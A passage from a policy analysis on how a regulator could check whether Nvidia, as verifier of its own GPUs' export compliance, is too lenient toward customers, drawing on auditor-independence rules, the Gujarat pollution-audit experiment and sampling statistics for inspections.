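Failing a GPU that presents a forged certificate is the chipmaker's equivalent of an auditor's going-concern opinion. The small estimates in an audit correspond to how much signal delay the chipmaker tolerates, or how many days a GPU may go without reporting. A regulator who sees Nvidia reject every forgery still knows little about how it treats a good customer whose GPUs have been offline for a week.

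### What US law forbids an auditor

After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Under the Act and the SEC's rules, an auditor can't sell an audit client bookkeeping, valuations, the design of financial information systems or several other services. Other work, such as tax advice, needs advance approval from the client's audit committee, a group of independent directors who also hire the auditor and set its fee. The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over to another partner after five years. A firm can't audit a company whose finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year.

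The SEC also applies a general test, which an auditor fails if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor can't be impartial. An auditor can fail without having favoured anyone.

These rules don't apply to a chipmaker that judges its customers' compliance with export law, but Nvidia would be far from independent by the SEC's standards.

| An auditor may not | Nvidia's nearest equivalent |
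| --- | --- |
| Own shares in the client | It held $99 billion of equity investments in July 2026, some of them in companies that buy its chips |
| Take a fee that depends on what it finds | It may lose a customer's future orders if the customer fails |
| Check its own work | It designed the GPUs, wrote the firmware and runs the monitoring service |
| Have a close business relationship with the client | It has promised to buy unrented capacity from some cloud companies and may share their rental revenue |

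An accounting firm with any one of these ties would have to end it or give up the audit. But the rules still allow the most basic tie, which is that the company under audit pays the auditor.

The SEC began to revisit this framework in 2026, starting with its guidance. In May its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, suggested that the oversight board could revise or rescind its own older independence rules, which conflict with newer SEC requirements. "They don't need their own rules," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (2026) reports that in June he denied any plan to weaken the standards. According to the Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, Hohl outlined three steps, and the last, possible changes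 to the SEC's own independence rules, would not be proposed until at least the following year.

Another proposal, made by the SEC on 19 May 2026, would exempt many more companies from having an auditor test their internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud in the accounts. It would raise one key size threshold from $700 million to $2 billion, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026) reports that most listed companies would then be exempt, although they would still have to maintain the controls and tell investors how well they work. Investors would have to rely more on companies' own reports about their controls.

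### The Gujarat experiment

The accounting studies compare auditors who already had different clients and fees, so something other than the fees may explain the results. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that avoided this problem by changing auditors' incentives at random. The researchers ran it for two years with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

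Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays a certified auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper: auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike them off for inaccurate reports.

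Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Many auditors can't have been taking all the samples, because the average price of an audit was too low to cover the work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. The others had new rules for 2009 and 2010:

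- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Central payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
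- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the difference by that pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how much readings normally vary. They then averaged the results. An auditor who matched the back-checks scored zero, and one who reported too little pollution scored below zero.

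Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with what came out of the chimneys and pipes in both groups.

| Pollution readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-check | 56% | 62% |
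| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

So auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant, and the reforms cut such reports by about 80%. The readings for soot and other airborne particles show how the auditors did this. Under the old system, 73% of their particle readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

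Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules, so the reforms did not simply attract more honest people. It seems that auditors could report honestly all along and did so when the incentives changed.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution readings were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, almost entirely because their wastewater was cleaner. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could also have been due to chance.

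The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the improvement, probably because they faced the harshest penalties. Over 70% of the regulator's actions against plants at more than ten times the limit involved a closure notice or cutting off electricity or water, compared with under 10% for plants just above the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator acted on them. The average reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

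Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each reform separately, so they tested them as a bundle. Nobody can say how much each reform contributed, but there are two clues. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to earn bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too.

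Random assignment, back-checks and higher pay probably depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditor, back-checks give only weak incentives, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher pay without doing better work, or hand some of it back to the plant. Even with random assignment, the old fee would not have covered the cost of taking the samples.

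About 30% of the plants filed no audit report in a typical year, and under the old system the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to file. The new rules did not significantly change how many filed. A better verifier can do little when it receives no evidence, and the same problem arises when a GPU stops responding.

Duflo and colleagues put the cost at roughly $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures tentative. They also warn that the effects could fade over a longer period, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

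### Garages that sell repairs, and agencies that rate their customers

Gujarat's auditors sold reports. A garage that inspects cars can also sell the repairs, which makes it more like a chipmaker. California drivers have long taken their cars to private garages for emissions tests, and many of these garages repair the cars that fail. A garage could therefore earn more today by failing a car that should pass.

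*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002), by the economist Thomas Hubbard, found that garages have a strong incentive to pass the cars they test. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. They also responded to a garage's overall failure rate, so a reputation for passing cars attracted new customers. A garage that sells repairs can gain from failing a car, but it risks losing the customer. Nvidia also depends on repeat custom, and it usually has even less to gain from a harsh verdict, because a customer that fails a compliance check doesn't need to buy a repair.

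Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Some charge the borrower and others charge investors. Duflo and colleagues summarise a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared the ratings one agency of each kind gave the same companies. The gap between their ratings widened when the agency that charged borrowers appeared to have more business at stake. This is what one would expect if leniency grows with the value of future orders. Comparing two agencies can't fully separate the effect of who pays from other differences between them, but those differences wouldn't easily explain why the gap widened in these cases.

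Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who compared two teams inside a single rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that produced the ratings, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Evidently, an organisation can act on a less accurate judgement even when one of its own teams has a better one.

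### Product revenue in place of an audit fee

These judges differ from Nvidia in what they earn, where their evidence comes from and how easily the other side can go elsewhere.

| Judge | Income from the party it judges | Source of the evidence | Alternatives for that party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor of a large company | Audit fee and permitted consulting | The company's books | A few large firms |
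| Gujarat auditor, old system | Audit fee | The auditor's own samples, if it took them | Dozens of firms |
| Californian garage | Test fee and repairs | A test on the garage's equipment | Many garages |
| Credit-rating agency | Rating fee, if the borrower pays | Mainly the borrower's accounts | A few large agencies |
| Nvidia | Chip sales, and in some cases shares or rent | GPUs and firmware that it designed | Few rival chips, and costly to switch |

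Unlike an auditor's client, who pays for a verdict, a neocloud pays Nvidia for computing power. A neocloud that obeys its licences would buy much the same GPUs whether Nvidia was strict or lenient, so Nvidia doesn't need a reputation for leniency to win its orders. Nvidia therefore has less temptation to be lenient than the auditors in Gujarat, where a factory with no interest in the measurements could shop for the cheapest favourable report. A shortage of chips reduces the temptation further.

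The sums involved strengthen the temptation. Nvidia's largest direct customer spent about $15.4 billion in one quarter of 2026, nearly 300 times what Enron paid Andersen in a year, and accounted for 16% of Nvidia's revenue. Reynolds and Francis mention an Australian auditing standard that suggested even a single office should earn no more than 15% of its revenue from one client. The comparison is imperfect because Nvidia's customer may well be a server maker, and most neoclouds must be much smaller, though Nvidia's investments and guarantees can add to its stake in them.

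Product revenue also makes the Gujarat remedy harder to copy. Central payment worked there because the auditor's financial tie to the plant was its fee. If BIS paid Nvidia a flat $10 million to judge the hypothetical customer with $1 billion of orders, Nvidia could still lose up to $748 million of profit by failing that customer. Accuracy pay has the same problem of scale. In Gujarat, the gap between the best and worst rates was 17,500 rupees, or 39% of the average fee. That was enough to matter to a small audit firm, but no plausible bonus would matter as much to Nvidia.

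### The judge built the instrument

The SEC bars auditors from keeping a client's books because they would then be checking their own work. Nvidia is in a similar position when it appraises GPUs it designed. Its knowledge of them helps it detect tampering, but it has less reason to report a weakness in its own product.

Nvidia's control of the keys and reference values also makes a back-check less independent. The engineering colleges in Gujarat took fresh samples at the plant, but a laboratory that rechecks a GPU's signed evidence relies on the same keys, firmware and reference values as the first check. It can catch a lenient appraisal policy, but not a flaw in any of these. Catching such a flaw requires evidence from outside Nvidia's system, such as an on-site count of serial numbers or a hardware test in another laboratory.

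A second appraiser of GPU evidence has one advantage over the colleges, because a GPU's signed reply doesn't change. Pollution varies from day to day, so an auditor could blame a mismatch on the ten days that typically passed before the back-check. With GPUs, anyone who has a copy of the reply, its timing, and the reference values and certificate status from that day can repeat the appraisal years later and spot a lenient verdict. That makes leniency more likely to be discovered and therefore less tempting, provided that someone other than Nvidia and the customer keeps the copies.

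### Few alternative suppliers

A customer that can easily leave has more power over its judge. In a 2013 study of 28 million vehicle emissions tests, Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel found that facilities with more local competitors passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Research on auditors partly supports this. Andersen's collapse reduced competition between auditors more in some American cities than in others. Geng, Zhang and Zhou used this difference in *Does Audit Market Competition Matter to Investors?* (2019) and found that stronger competition raised the interest and other costs that audit clients paid on bank loans. The effect was larger for clients that mattered more to their auditor. Lenders apparently trusted auditors less when the auditors had to compete harder for business.

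Nvidia's customers can't threaten to leave as easily as a small auditor's clients can. To switch, a typical neocloud would have to adapt its software and persuade its tenants to accept another company's chips. In this respect, Nvidia should find it easier than a small auditor to deliver bad news.

But a judge without competitors can become careless. In a dissertation on the accounting market, Ho (2019) found that audit quality was highest at an intermediate level of competition, because an auditor with a monopoly had little reason to put in effort. In DeAngelo's terms, a monopolist may be willing to report what it discovers but not look hard for it. An inventory check that left the crates unopened would fit this pattern.

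Nvidia also lacks two of the restraints on auditors. Companies left Andersen because its audits no longer reassured investors, but a neocloud has no similar reason to stop buying good chips from a company that judges compliance leniently. Investors who lose money on false accounts can also sue the auditor, which Reynolds and Francis think helps to explain why auditors were strict with large clients. Diverted chips harm national security, so there may be nobody who can sue over a loss. Most of the restraint therefore has to come from the government.

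The government may hesitate to punish a supplier it can't replace. After Andersen's collapse, the remaining four large firms audited 98% of American public companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, warned that losing another would further reduce large companies' choice. Those companies could still hire another auditor, though, and other firms bought most of Andersen's practices. No other company could take over Nvidia's part in attesting the GPUs it has already sold, because their certificates lead back to Nvidia.

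## Testing whether the chipmaker's verdicts are too lenient

The back-checks in Gujarat exposed false reports by repeating the auditors' measurements. A regulator could check a chipmaker's verdicts in much the same way, and could also replay a GPU's old evidence or buy GPUs to use as test cases. Five tests are worth running because each misses some leniency that another can catch.

### Submitting cases with known answers

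The regulator buys GPUs through ordinary dealers, gives some of them known faults and enrols them all under the name of a company that has agreed to help. It uses real GPUs because only they can produce evidence with a valid Nvidia signature. One might run firmware older than the policy allows, another might go silent for a week, and a third might operate in a different country from the one on its licence. The regulator records the correct verdict for each GPU in advance. It leaves some GPUs faultless because otherwise a chipmaker could get a perfect score by failing every GPU.

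This test can show that the chipmaker never enforces a written rule. It also measures reporting delays well, because the regulator knows exactly when the fault began.

This test is much weaker at finding favouritism towards large customers. Nvidia's attestation services require an account key, so the company can tell whose GPU it is judging, and it has no large order to lose by failing a GPU from a small new account. To test for favouritism, the regulator would have to persuade a large customer to enrol GPUs with the same faults without telling Nvidia.

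The number of cases also limits what the regulator can conclude. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a medical paper about trials with few patients, gives an exact upper bound for a failure rate when *n* trials produce no failures. The bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95% confidence. If the chipmaker correctly rejects all 20 faulty GPUs, the bound is 13.9%, so it might still pass nearly one in seven such GPUs.

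### Appraising the same evidence again

In the second test, a laboratory repeats the chipmaker's appraisals from the stored evidence, using the written policy that applied at the time. Checking 100,000 GPUs once a day produces 36.5 million verdicts a year, but software can repeat all the appraisals, so the laboratory needn't rely on a sample.

Suppose 9,200 GPUs in a fleet of 10,000 should pass under the written policy, but the chipmaker passed 9,900. The laboratory would find 700 passes that the policy doesn't allow, and the chipmaker would have to produce a recorded exception for each.

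If the chipmaker wrote a lenient policy and followed it, the laboratory's verdicts under that policy will match the chipmaker's. The laboratory should therefore check the same evidence again under a stricter policy, and record how many passes become failures and whose GPUs are affected. This second check still can't detect false evidence, such as a reply signed with a stolen key.

A chipmaker might also alter or withhold awkward records. This would be harder if it sent the regulator a hash of each day's records, a short code that would change if anyone edited them. The regulator could later demand records at random and count any missing one as a failure. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates the odds for this kind of scheme. If each record has a 10% chance of selection, the regulator is more than 99% likely to draw at least one of fifty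 bad records, but only 10% likely to draw a single bad one. A hash doesn't reveal records the chipmaker left out from the start, so the regulator should also compare the number of records with the number of enrolled GPUs.

### Inspecting chips that passed

The third test is to pick GPUs at random from those that passed and locate them in person. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the steps. Before the visit, inspectors collect the inventory, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will guide them. At the site, they check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, look for tampered labels and photograph the equipment.

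Inspectors should also switch the equipment on. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment in the Super Micro case alleges that smugglers showed inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. A replica like that couldn't sign a nonce that the inspector had just generated.

If someone extracted a GPU's key, another device could sign in its place. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead, and reports up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

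BIS could also pick serial numbers and give owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office for inspection, a scheme that Avellar and Grunewald call random return requests. This might have helped with Megaspeed's unopened crates, since owners can ship a GPU that is still in its box.

Inspections can find diverted GPUs that passed every remote check but, like Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed, they can't show who uses a GPU remotely or where it goes after the inspection. Unannounced inspections work better, because an owner with enough warning can move diverted chips back. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic" on-site audits as one acceptable way to secure exported chips. That wording seems to allow an annual visit on a date the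 owner knows in advance.

### How many chips to check

If a share *r* of passed chips are false passes, a random check misses them with probability 1 − *r*, and *n* independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

An inspector may also examine a false pass and not recognise it. If inspectors recognise one with probability *d*, then *r* × *d* replaces *r* in the formula.

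| Share of passes that are false | False passes among 100,000 GPUs | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks if inspectors recognise only half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 | 5,990 |

An inspection programme can become impractical if inspectors miss what they are looking for. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calculates how many inspections it would take to find hidden groups of 16 chips that jointly train an AI model. In one scenario, it would take 24,112 a year if every visit to the right place found the chips, and 48,224 if half did. By comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

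When *n* checks find no false passes, the 95% upper bound on *r* is about 3/*n*. After 299 such checks, the regulator can be 95% confident that false passes make up no more than about 1%. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs could still include 1,000 diverted ones, worth about $45 million at the import price of Megaspeed's chips.

Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, a sample of 299 GPUs from a year-old inventory list would have a 74% chance of including at least one that had been replaced. Inspectors therefore need the repair records before they count a missing chip as a false pass.

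### Drawing sites and warehouses at random

Chips at one site share an owner, a manager and a network connection, so if one has a false pass, the others are more likely to have one too. Suppose a fleet has 100 sites with 1,000 GPUs each, and all the false passes are at a single site where every GPU is missing. The overall share of false passes is 1%, so checking 299 GPUs drawn at random from the whole fleet gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, but inspectors would have to visit about 95 sites. If they make all 299 checks at one randomly chosen site, the chance falls to 1%. If they divide the checks among ten randomly chosen sites, it is 10%.

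If five of the 100 sites were bad, 45 random visits would be enough. That is fewer than the 59 in the table because inspectors wouldn't visit the same site twice.

Chips at one site are usually only partly alike. Statisticians account for this by dividing the number of checks by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of chips checked at each site and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For 300 checks spread over ten sites with a *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9. The sample is then equivalent to about 77 independent checks, and a clean result gives an upper bound of 3.9% rather than 1%. Agricultural inspectors have the same problem with insects, and NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling*, a North American plant-protection manual, has a separate method for pests that cluster.

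The regulator has to choose the sites itself, because a customer might offer the one most likely to pass. It should start with the serial numbers of the GPUs that the chipmaker and server makers shipped, and ask where each GPU is. A list of data centres would leave out GPUs in warehouses, repair depots and unopened crates, where they can sit offline for months. Larger sites should have a higher chance of selection, but every site needs some chance, or smugglers will use the exempt ones.

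### Counting refused access

Suppose inspectors select 299 GPUs and find 269 in order, but the owners of the other 30 refuse access. If the regulator ignores the refusals, the upper bound on false passes is about 1.1%. If it counts all 30 as false passes, the share in the sample is 10% and the upper bound is about 13%. The regulator should publish both bounds. It shouldn't replace the 30 with more accessible GPUs, because owners of noncompliant GPUs have the most reason to refuse.

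US meat regulators already penalise plants for refusing an audit. According to FSIS's *Audits of the U.S. Meat, Poultry, and Egg Products Inspection System*, when a plant declines a visit by foreign auditors, the agency immediately removes its eligibility to export to that country. A data centre might have a good reason to refuse, such as a flood or another government's inspection. BIS could then set a new date and withhold the pass until inspectors have been let in.

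### Comparing large and small customers

For the fourth test, the regulator compares pass rates, exceptions and reporting delays between customers with a lot of pending business and customers with little. The raw figures can mislead. In this invented example, customers asked the chipmaker to excuse 400 failed checks:

| Reason for the request | Granted to large customers | Granted to small customers |
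| --- | --- | --- |
| Network fault | 135 of 150 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Old firmware | 25 of 50 (50%) | 75 of 150 (50%) |
| All requests | 160 of 200 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

Large customers seem to get better treatment only because they had more network faults. The gap disappears when the regulator compares requests made for the same reason. The regulator should also compare GPUs of the same generation, in similar countries and with similar network connections.

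If the chipmaker had instead granted 40 of the large customers' 50 firmware requests, the gap would be 30 percentage points (80% against 50%). Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about once in 5,000 tries, assuming the requests were independent. The evidence would be weaker if one customer had filed 30 of the 50 requests.

The regulator should also include open cases when it measures reporting delays. Suppose the chipmaker reported six of ten large-customer cases to BIS after 20 days, and the other four are still under review after 200. The average for reported cases is 20 days, which seems prompt only because it leaves out the four slowest. The regulator should measure how many of all ten cases remain unreported after 30, 60 and 90 days.

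Comparing verdicts across groups of customers can't detect a chipmaker that is equally lenient to everyone. It also requires enough customers in each group, and Nvidia has only a handful of very large ones, so somebody has to read their individual files.

### Looking for results just inside a limit

Gujarat's auditors reported too many readings just below the legal limit, which showed that they were being lenient. A regulator could look for similar clustering just inside the limits for signal delays, days of silence, or the share of GPUs that pass at each site.

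Suppose the limit on signal delay is 5 milliseconds. If 60 GPUs have delays between 4.5 and 5 milliseconds, one would expect roughly 60 between 5 and 5.5. If there are only 20, chance is very unlikely to explain the shortfall. The bands shouldn't be much narrower than half a millisecond, because even the best accuracy that Voltgrid News cites is equivalent to a third of a millisecond of delay.

Results can also pile up just below 5 milliseconds for an innocent reason, if the software repeats a slow test until one reply passes and then stops. The chipmaker can prevent this by sending every GPU the same number of challenges and keeping all the replies. The regulator should also check when the limit last changed and which customers the change helped. Looking for this pile-up won't catch any GPU that the chipmaker has exempted from the limit.

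### Separating leniency from error

A careless verifier wrongly passes some GPUs and wrongly fails others, but these mistakes shouldn't depend on how much the customer is about to spend. Suppose the tests find 40 wrong passes and 40 wrong failures, and customers with large pending orders own half of the GPUs tested. Those customers should have about 20 of each. If they have 32 of the wrong passes and eight of the wrong failures, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. They would get 32 or more of the wrong passes by chance only about once in 11,000 tries.

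Mistakes can favour large customers for reasons other than favouritism. Their networks may be harder to measure, or they may employ people who are good at answering the chipmaker's questions. The timing of the mistakes can help separate these explanations. Favouritism should grow when demand is weak or a big order is close, while a complicated network would cause errors in every quarter.

A chipmaker also has an honest reason to loosen its limits, which is to avoid failing compliant customers. In Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS budget would mean more outreach, enforcement* (2025), former BIS agent Dunlap said that location checks would produce many "false positives" and waste the time of both companies and BIS. If the chipmaker loosens a limit for this reason, small customers as well as large ones should be wrongly failed less often.

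### Records the chipmaker must keep

| Record | What the regulator needs it for |
| --- | --- |
| Serial number, buyer, last known site and repair history of each GPU | Drawing the sample and explaining missing chips |
| Signed evidence, nonce and timing of every reply, including slow and failed ones | Repeating the appraisal and looking for crowded results |
| Reference values, certificate status and policy in force each day | Repeating the appraisal under the right rules |
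| Requests for exceptions, including refused ones, with reasons and names | Comparing customers |
| Dates of the first anomaly, each review step and any report to BIS | Measuring delay |
| Requests for access and the answers | Counting refusals |
| Pending orders, unpaid bills, investments and guarantees for each customer | Grouping customers by what the chipmaker could lose |

The chipmaker should deliver these on a fixed schedule, before it knows which cases the regulator will examine. Export rules don't yet require all of them. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's general recordkeeping rules don't cover inventory logs, although data centres with a special authorisation must keep them and report twice a year.

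BIS could demand more through conditions on the licences it introduced in November for Malaysia and four other countries. Those conditions would not cover every company, because BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts companies with American headquarters or parents from the licence requirement for those countries if they meet certain reporting rules.

### Inspection costs and BIS capacity

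Physical inspection is probably the most expensive of the five tests. Grunewald estimates in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if larger sites get more visits. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, which is roughly $3,000 per inspection and 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. Grunewald calls the estimate an upper bound, but $3,000 seems low if an inspector has to fly in and test hardware. Even if inspections cost ten times as much, the total would be only 0.05% of the chips' purchase price.

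Inspections are limited more by staff than by money. At Grunewald's rate, 100,000 GPUs would need 84 inspections a year. BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all the goods it controls, and Grunewald reports that a single officer covers Southeast Asia and Australasia. That officer would have to inspect more than one site a week for these GPUs alone.

BIS had 12 such officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). For fiscal 2027, it has asked Congress for 40 more and a budget increase from $235 million to $450 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. New posts may be hard to fill, since Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports staff turnover of nearly 20%.

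Some evidence suggests that inspections are a poor use of scarce staff. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology simulated more than 10 million scenarios. One of them told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. GICHD, a Geneva centre that advises on mine clearance, reported in 2012 that external quality control was expensive and added negligible confidence that cleared land was safe.

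Neither finding settles the matter for a chipmaker with a conflict of interest. If the chipmaker runs the servers and sets the limits, signal timing can't reveal that those limits are too generous, even though it may be the cheapest way to search for chips. Re-inspection adds little only when the first check was good, and Nvidia reportedly undercounted Megaspeed's chips.

BIS could use most visits to follow up suspicious results and reserve some for sites chosen at random. Only the random visits should count towards an estimate of *r*, because visits prompted by suspicion would make false passes look more common than they are.

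## Limiting what verification traffic tells the chipmaker about its customers

A chipmaker must collect signed replies, timings and serial numbers before it can give them to a regulator. This verification traffic, which includes the messages sent during checks and the records of them, can show how many chips a customer is running, roughly where they are and how old their software is. Nvidia sells to these customers, owns shares in some and competes with others, so it could profit from the traffic even if it judged every customer's compliance fairly.

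### What Nvidia can see

For a remote appraisal, NRAS needs the nonce, the GPU's signed measurements and its certificate. Each certificate belongs to a single GPU, so each request identifies a particular chip. Nvidia can also see when each request arrives, the network address it comes from and the account key it uses. Nvidia could delete all of this after returning the signed result without affecting later appraisals, so any logging is a choice about how to run the service.

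| Information | Does the check need it? | What a log could show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU's certificate | Yes | Which chips report, and how many |
| Firmware and driver versions | Yes | How quickly the customer updates |
| Network address | Only to return the answer | The network, and often the region |
| Time of the request | Only to reject stale replies | When machines start up or go quiet |
| Account key | Only to control access | Which company sent the request |
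| Signal delay | Only for a location check | Rough distance from a server |
| Memory use, power and temperature | No (fleet monitoring only) | How busy the chips are |

A customer that runs the local verifier sends Nvidia no measurements, but Nvidia still receives requests for reference values and certificate status. A request for reference values shows which driver or firmware version the customer has. If a status request is for the GPU's own certificate, Nvidia can tell which chip the customer is checking, but a certificate higher in the chain may cover thousands of chips.

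Fleet Intelligence collects far more. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists each item and the reason for collecting it. The items include every GPU's serial number, the machine's public and private network addresses, the time it last started, an identifier that survives restarts, and the serial numbers of its disks. The agent also reports memory use, clock speeds and errors at regular intervals. Most of the reasons are sensible. For example, Nvidia wants GPU serial numbers for warranty claims and inventories.

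The agent also records who made the machine's central processor, and the example in Nvidia's list is an AMD chip. Nvidia also makes central processors, so it could use this field to decide which customers to approach. Nvidia says the agent collects only "machine telemetry and state data", which should exclude a customer's models and training data.

### What the terms allow

Nvidia's licence terms for its attestation software, last modified in September 2026, say that the company will collect service metadata, attestation data and telemetry from the software. Under the terms, it may also collect network addresses and the certificates that identify individual GPUs, to provide the service and "for security, debugging and troubleshooting purposes". Nvidia's privacy notice for NRAS gives the same purposes. Neither document mentions pricing, sales or investment, so a customer would have good grounds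 to object if Nvidia used the data for any of these.

It is unclear, though, whether the purposes listed in the sentence about addresses and identities also limit the use of the metadata and telemetry in the sentence before. Nvidia promises to delete data "when no longer needed for such purposes" but doesn't say how many days that will be. "Security" might include export compliance, but neither document mentions export compliance or reporting to a government. A regulator that plans to rely on these records should ask Nvidia to add export compliance as a purpose, and customers should ask it to rule out commercial uses explicitly.

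Nvidia's 2025 terms for a free research version of the service forbid customers to use its output to develop competing products without Nvidia's written approval. The terms contain no matching promise that Nvidia won't use a customer's data to compete with that customer, only the same general list of purposes.

Under the September 2026 terms, a cloud company also cannot stop its tenants from using Nvidia's attestation services directly. This protects tenants, who may not trust the cloud company to check its own machines. But when a tenant uses its own account key to send a request about a GPU that Nvidia sold to a neocloud, Nvidia can see that the tenant is renting from that neocloud. With enough such requests, it could reconstruct part of the neocloud's customer list.

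### 15,000 chips bought, 9,000 reporting

Suppose a customer has bought 15,000 chips. In March 12,000 distinct chips request attestation, and in June only 9,000 do. The chipmaker then knows that 6,000 chips, or 40% of the purchase, sent no requests in June, and it can use the certificates to identify which ones, which it couldn't do from the totals alone.

| Chips | If June brought no new chips | If every remaining chip first appeared in June |
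| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported in both months | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Reported in March only | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Reported in June only | 0 | 3,000 |
| Reported in neither month | 3,000 | 0 |

In the first case, the chipmaker might guess that 3,000 chips are still in their boxes and that the customer has resold another 3,000 or replaced them with a rival's hardware. In the second, no chips are left in boxes, but half the chips from March stopped sending verification traffic just as new ones arrived, which looks more like a customer moving its older machines elsewhere, perhaps to another company. The real figures could fall anywhere between these two cases.

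All of these guesses could be wrong. The customer may have switched some machines to the local verifier, or its tenants may have stopped running the confidential workloads that require attestation. An account key may have expired. A site may be short of electricity or waiting for cooling equipment. The customer may also have started caching certificate status responses to keep its business private, which would make it look less busy.

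A detailed log helps to narrow down why chips have stopped responding. If 3,000 chips behind one network address stop within a minute, a power cut or a network fault is likely. If they stop a rack at a time over six weeks, the customer is probably removing them. If some reappear under another company's account, the customer may have sold or leased them.

Without such clues, the inference is weak. Suppose 10% of customers are moving to a rival's chips, and 60% of those show a fall this large, as do 15% of the others. A customer with such a fall then has a 31% chance of moving to a rival. That is too low for a regulator to fail the customer, but it is triple the original 10%, which is enough to justify a sales call.

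### The commercial value of knowing

The chipmaker could most simply use verification traffic in price negotiations. Suppose a customer wants another 10,000 chips at $30,000 each and asks for a 5% discount, worth $15 million. If the chipmaker can see that the customer's existing chips are busy day and night, it knows how badly the customer needs more and can refuse. If it sees that thousands are idle, it might offer a better price to save the sale.

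When chips are scarce, the chipmaker also has to decide who gets them first. It could reasonably use the verification log to favour customers who install chips promptly over those who leave them in a warehouse. It could also use the log to find customers who are running fewer of its chips each month and put them at the back of the queue. A customer whose delivery is late could not tell from the delay which of these was the reason.

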